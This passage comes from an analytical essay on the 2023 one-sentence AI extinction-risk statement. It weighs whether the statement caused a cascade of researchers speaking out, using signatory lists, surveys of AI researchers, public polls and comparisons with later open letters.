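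Other explanations predict different patterns. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have changed researchers' minds, or the organisers may have gathered everyone who was ready to speak out, leaving few others to do so later.

| Explanation | Worry in anonymous surveys | People speaking in public |
|---|---|---|
| The names set off a cascade | About the same | More after 30 May, especially near earlier signers |
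| New AI systems changed minds | Rises | More from the winter of 2022–23 onwards, in many places |
| The organisers found everyone who was ready | About the same | A jump on 30 May, then few more |

Several of these could be true at once. The number of researchers who speak is

speakers = worried researchers × share of the worried who speak

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 researchers are worried and one in fifteen of those speaks publicly, for a total of 20 speakers. A year later, 600 are worried and one in four of those speaks, for a total of 150. Of the 130 additional speakers, changed minds alone would have added 20 and greater willingness to speak alone would have added 55. The remaining 55 are speaking because both changed. The greater willingness need not come from a cascade, because researchers might have grown bolder after using ChatGPT, without noticing who else had spoken.

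### How the list grew

The Center for AI Safety publishes names but no running total, so the best way to measure growth is to compare old copies of the list. On 31 May 2023, the day after the launch, the list had 134 people from Hinton at the top down to the Center's director, Hendrycks, with many more below him. A copy from 2024 has 190 people in the same stretch, made up of the original 134 and 56 new names, an increase of 42 per cent.

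The newcomers include Bill Gates, the philosopher Peter Singer, the congressman Ted Lieu, a co-founder of OpenAI, a former prime minister of Nepal and an Apollo astronaut. The Center placed their names among the existing ones, so the order of the list does not show who signed when.

The prominent part of the list grew steadily, but this was hardly a cascade. The count may understate how many people signed, because the Center left out anyone it did not consider noteworthy. Some of the 56 may have signed before the launch and been waiting for the Center to check their names, in which case the published list cannot have persuaded them.

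Many of the names also have little to do with silence among AI researchers. The May list includes a professor of art, a haematologist and an assistant professor of exercise science. These signatories may have been sincerely worried, but they did not need protection from ridicule by machine-learning colleagues.

### Signers and their colleagues

Signatures clustered by workplace. The May list has at least ten people from the University of Toronto besides Hinton, and the later copy adds three. The May list also has more than 30 people from Google DeepMind, whose chief executive had signed, and the later copy adds four DeepMind researchers. By contrast, CIO Dive noted at the launch that nobody from Amazon or the AI company Hugging Face had signed. The later copy includes one research scientist from Meta, where LeCun openly dismissed such fears.

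More than 20 of the 56 newcomers named a company or university as their affiliation that already had someone on the May list. A cascade among colleagues would produce this pattern, but so would several other things. Toronto and Google DeepMind employ many AI experts, and people who work together tend to read the same papers and hire people who think like them. The organisers also circulated the text at particular labs. If they sent it to a hundred people at one company and nobody at another, all the signatures would come from the first company even if none of its employees cared what the others did.

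A fair comparison would require knowing how many people the organisers approached at each place. It would also help to know how many had spoken about extinction before the statement existed.

### Who was speaking for the first time

The most famous signers, such as Yudkowsky, Bengio and Hinton, are poor examples of people breaking a silence, because they had already spoken publicly about AI risk. So had Gates. One commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, a launch-day post on the discussion site LessWrong, was pleased to have a new list to cite instead of the usual appeal to Gates, Musk and Stephen Hawking.

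Some company leaders had also endorsed a milder version of the idea years earlier. According to the explainer *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, leaders of AI labs agreed to the Asilomar Principles, a set of 23 guidelines from a 2017 conference. One of them says that people should plan for and mitigate catastrophic and existential risks from AI. Endorsing it as part of a long list was less conspicuous than signing a single sentence about extinction risk.

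The better candidates are lesser-known professors and lab employees. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the Center had convinced major industry players to "come out publicly". This agrees with what Hendrycks told Roose about private concerns, but neither account identifies who had been silent until then.

A signature is also only one act of speaking. If the statement made the subject easier to raise, a signer might next have mentioned it in a lecture, and a colleague who had not signed might have mentioned it at lunch. The LessWrong reader who welcomed the list thought the long years of keeping quiet "might have just ended", but cautioned that this might not be true or might not last. The reader added that signers could still play down what they had said, as Schneier did within two days.

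There is better evidence that some people stayed silent. In 2025, two years after the statement, Soares was still meeting members of Congress who shared his fears in private but would not say so in public. Politicians are not AI researchers, though, and fear of their voters may outweigh any reassurance they get from Hinton's signature. By September 2026, as Axios reported, leading researchers routinely gave odds of catastrophe, so many of them had begun to speak by then. But three years is a long time in AI, and a cascade that began in June 2023 is only one possible explanation.

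### Newspapers and governments

A week after the statement's release, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter listed coverage by the New York Times, CNN, Fox News, Bloomberg and the BBC. Wide coverage can help people speak because it lets them assume that others have heard the news. It also exposed a wide audience to suspicion of the company chiefs' motives. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility of a marketing ploy on the day the statement was released.

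Hendrycks justified the statement to ABC by saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". Press coverage achieves that aim directly, whether or not any silent researchers speak up afterwards.

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." He added that he had stressed to AI companies the importance of guardrails. The statement had therefore reached a head of government within days, though saying that the government is looking carefully at something does not commit it to act.

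In Washington, Jean-Pierre, who had laughed that spring at a question about AI killing everyone, now had to answer questions about the statement. She called AI one of the most powerful technologies of our time and said we must mitigate its risks before we can seize its opportunities. This answer was more serious, but it was general enough to apply equally well to a risk like biased hiring software.

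The Center for AI Safety gave a more specific example of a change in the White House, the Biden administration's new plan for AI research. The plan, released on 23 May, a week before the statement, called for work on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" (AI that can match people across most tasks). Officials were evidently taking the subject more seriously before the statement came out.

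The clearest official response came in September, when Ursula von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, read out the whole sentence in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*. She first said that AI would improve health care, raise productivity and help address climate change, then attributed the warning to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported that she also called for a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

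Von der Leyen could quote the signatories, so she did not need to claim expertise in AI or estimate the danger herself. The statement gave her cover, much as Hinton's name might give cover to a student. But no one supposes that she had secretly feared extinction for years and was waiting until it was safe to say so. Her speech is therefore very weak evidence of a cascade among scientists, though it is good evidence that the statement made the subject easier for officials to mention.

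### What researchers thought in private

The best evidence about private opinion comes from two large surveys of AI researchers, one in 2022 and the other in the autumn of 2023. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and the 2023 statement all came out between the two surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the answers.

| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, average 15.7% | Median 5%, average 16.2% |
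| Chance that human inability to control AI does so | Median 10%, average 20.5% | Median 10%, average 19.4% |
| Average chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 14% | 9% |
| Researchers who put that chance at 10% or more | 48% | 38% |

Researchers' estimates of extinction risk barely changed, and they became somewhat less worried about the broader category of extremely bad outcomes. If more of them were speaking publicly about the risk by the end of 2023, a general rise in private worry is unlikely to be the reason. This fits the cascade explanation and counts against the view that ChatGPT persuaded the field to worry.

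It does not rule out conversion, however. The survey did not follow the same individuals, and only 149 and 162 people answered the two extinction questions in 2022, so a modest change could be hard to detect. Several hundred signers could have changed their minds, as Hinton and Bengio did, without affecting the median of a large field, especially if others became less worried.

Researchers surveyed in 2023 also expected machines to match human performance 13 to 48 years earlier than similar researchers had expected in 2022, depending on how the question was worded. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent both times, but now expects the danger in 20 years instead of 50, has more reason to speak. The survey is therefore better evidence against a rise in the perceived likelihood of extinction than against a rise in its perceived urgency.

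The answers also suggest that a worried researcher could still expect scepticism in late 2023. About 55 per cent of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. Some of them may have been thinking of the public's fears of killer robots rather than Hinton's fears. But at least 70 per cent of respondents also wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, a share only slightly larger than in 2022.

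Many researchers may have stayed quiet because they knew little about the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a later survey in which many highly skilled machine learning experts had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. A list of worried colleagues could make these people curious, but it could not lead them to reveal a fear they did not have.

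### ChatGPT, the pause letter and Hinton

Before the Center published its statement, OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, thousands of people had signed the pause letter, and Altman had warned the Senate. Hinton had left Google, and AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023) quotes his warning, "These things are getting smarter than us." Anyone waiting for a sign that the subject was becoming respectable had already seen several. The statement may have reflected the effects of those earlier events and received credit for them because it put so many names in one place.

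This explanation fits the timing well, but the statement could still have had an effect. Few people from the leading labs had signed the pause letter, and Hinton's resignation could reassure only those who trusted him. The heads of the companies and dozens of their staff signed the statement. In a threshold model, the earlier events and the statement could each have brought in people the other would not have. The earlier events could also have lowered everyone's threshold, and the statement could then have supplied the initial signatories.

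People can change their minds about extinction risk quickly. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, where Soares spoke for about 13 minutes and then took objections and questions for about 48 more. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk afterwards and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

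The numbers are small, the audience had chosen to attend, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more worry after the talk. Even so, the difference between newcomers and experts is suggestive. The arguments might well have persuaded a researcher who first considered extinction in the spring of 2023, but a longtime specialist who began to speak that summer is more likely to have needed others to speak out too.

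### Records that could settle it

The Center probably holds some of the most useful evidence. The dates it checked signatures would show the rough order in which people signed. Combined with a record of which names each person had seen, they could show whether others in a lab signed after one member did. The names of people who declined would be just as informative, though the Center has good reason to keep those private.

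To test for a cascade after the launch, somebody could search the talks, interviews, papers and posts of a fixed sample of AI researchers for mentions of extinction before and after 30 May. Suppose that at labs with signers, 2 per cent of researchers had mentioned it before the launch and 12 per cent had done so a year later, while at similar labs without signers the share rose from 2 to 5 per cent. The rise at labs without signers shows what might have happened anyway, so the additional 7 percentage points at labs with signers would be a rough estimate of the effect of having colleagues on the list. The estimate would be too high if the organisers had picked labs where people were already about to speak.

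Researchers could also test whether pluralistic ignorance fell by asking people in the field to guess how many of their colleagues were worried. Existing surveys measure only how many actually are. The 2023 survey asked a similar question on a different subject, which was how far respondents disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when human-level AI would arrive; 44 per cent answered "not much", 46 per cent "a moderate amount" and 10 per cent "a lot". If researchers had guessed in April 2023 that 10 per cent of their field feared extinction, and in July that 40 per cent did, while the true figure stayed at 40, the organisers could say that they had corrected a false belief.

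### What the public made of the same sentence

Pollsters have put the exact sentence to the public several times.

| When | Who answered | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | American adults, online | 59% |
| July 2023 | 1,001 American voters | 70% |
| 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | About 40% |
| March 2026, before the book talk | 89 people in the audience | 93% |
| March 2026, after the book talk | The same 89 people | 96% |

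These figures can't be read as a trend because each comes from a different group of people. The increase between June and July 2023 compares all adults with voters, in polls by different firms. Pollsters could not have asked about the sentence before it was public, but Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults on 14 April about extinction from AI and a pause in research, which provides a record of public concern from shortly before the statement.

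The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that students who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree with the sentence than those who had not. They may have learned something worrying in class, or students who already took AI seriously may have been more likely to enrol. Either way, some of those who agreed knew something about the technology.

The book talk shows that whether someone agrees with the sentence says little about how high they think the risk is. Nearly everyone in the audience agreed at the start, so the share who agreed could hardly rise, even though the median estimate of the risk rose from the 40 to 60 per cent range to the 60 to 80 per cent range.

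### Later statements that asked for something

Later campaigners did the opposite and put a demand in the text. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, urged governments to agree on limits that AI must never cross. A month later, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

| Text | Length | Demand | Signatures | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
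|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Seven paragraphs | A six-month halt to training the largest models | 31,810 in total | Did not sign |
| 2023 statement, May 2023 | 22 words | None | More than 350 at launch | All three signed |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | A few paragraphs | An international agreement on limits by the end of 2026 | More than 200 at launch | Did not sign |
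| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 30 words | A prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | More than 800 at launch | Did not sign |

The two shortest texts make the most useful comparison because they differ in length by only eight words and Hinton and Bengio signed both. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed only the one that made no demand of them. This further suggests that the missing demand mattered more to the company chiefs than the brevity did. The Asilomar Principles also support this view, since lab leaders accepted a much longer text that did not require them to stop anything. As *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* puts it, the signatories of these texts "differed along with the ideas expressed".

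The comparison is imperfect because more than two years passed between the two short texts, the companies had become richer and more competitive, and different organisations collected the signatures.

Texts with demands can also fail more visibly. The labs did not adopt the pause demanded in the earlier open letter, and they went on to build systems much more powerful than GPT-4. The one-sentence statement's signers made no specific request, so nobody could be seen refusing one.

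An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" had more than 1,100 signatures from AI company employees when it appeared in July 2026. These employees may be late members of a cascade that began in 2023, when a few dozen lab staff signed the Center's sentence. But they had also watched three more years of rapid progress at close range, and some of them were probably still students in 2023.

A company that endorses a letter by its own employees makes it safer for the rest of its staff to sign, as Altman's signature did in 2023, but some of them will then sign to agree with management. Signatures collected before an endorsement are therefore more informative about what employees believe. The company may risk little by endorsing the letter. A promise to slow down if every competitor does so carries almost no risk until the competitors agree, while a company that slowed down first would risk losing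 customers and staff.

### Looking back

A signatory who later returned to the LessWrong post gave one of the most favourable judgements, calling the statement the most important one on AI risk to date. The signatory wrote that ChatGPT had brought the idea that AI could be very capable into the *Overton window*, the range of views people can express in public without seeming extreme, and that the statement had done the same for the idea that AI could cause extinction. The signatory shows the statement and some of its signatories' names in almost every talk to charities, business leaders and government officials.

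This is one person's impression, and a signer has reason to think well of the statement. But the slide is an example of how the statement might still be useful long after the news coverage ended. A speaker whose concerns might once have been dismissed as science fiction can begin by showing that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three companies signed it. Her audience doesn't need to remember its release in May 2023, and it matters little to her whether the signers influenced one another.

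Others thought from the start that the statement said too little. A commenter on the same post called it a probably necessary step, but objected that the signers had not acknowledged a substantial probability of extinction. Another thought a list of specific dangers, with each signer's estimate of their likelihood, would have been much more useful.

Krueger told the Canadian committee that 2023 had been "a watershed moment", but that the world was "not yet taking the steps that are needed". He said the AI companies had since become extremely powerful, which made them harder to regulate. He thought superintelligent AI might be about five years away if nobody intervened, and that countries should not wait for more evidence.

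His disappointment is compatible with the signatory's praise, because officials can discuss extinction without embarrassment and still do very little about it. Some may find it easier to do little once they have shown that they take the subject seriously. Krueger asked the committee for an international slowdown or pause and said the issue should be every nation's top foreign policy priority.
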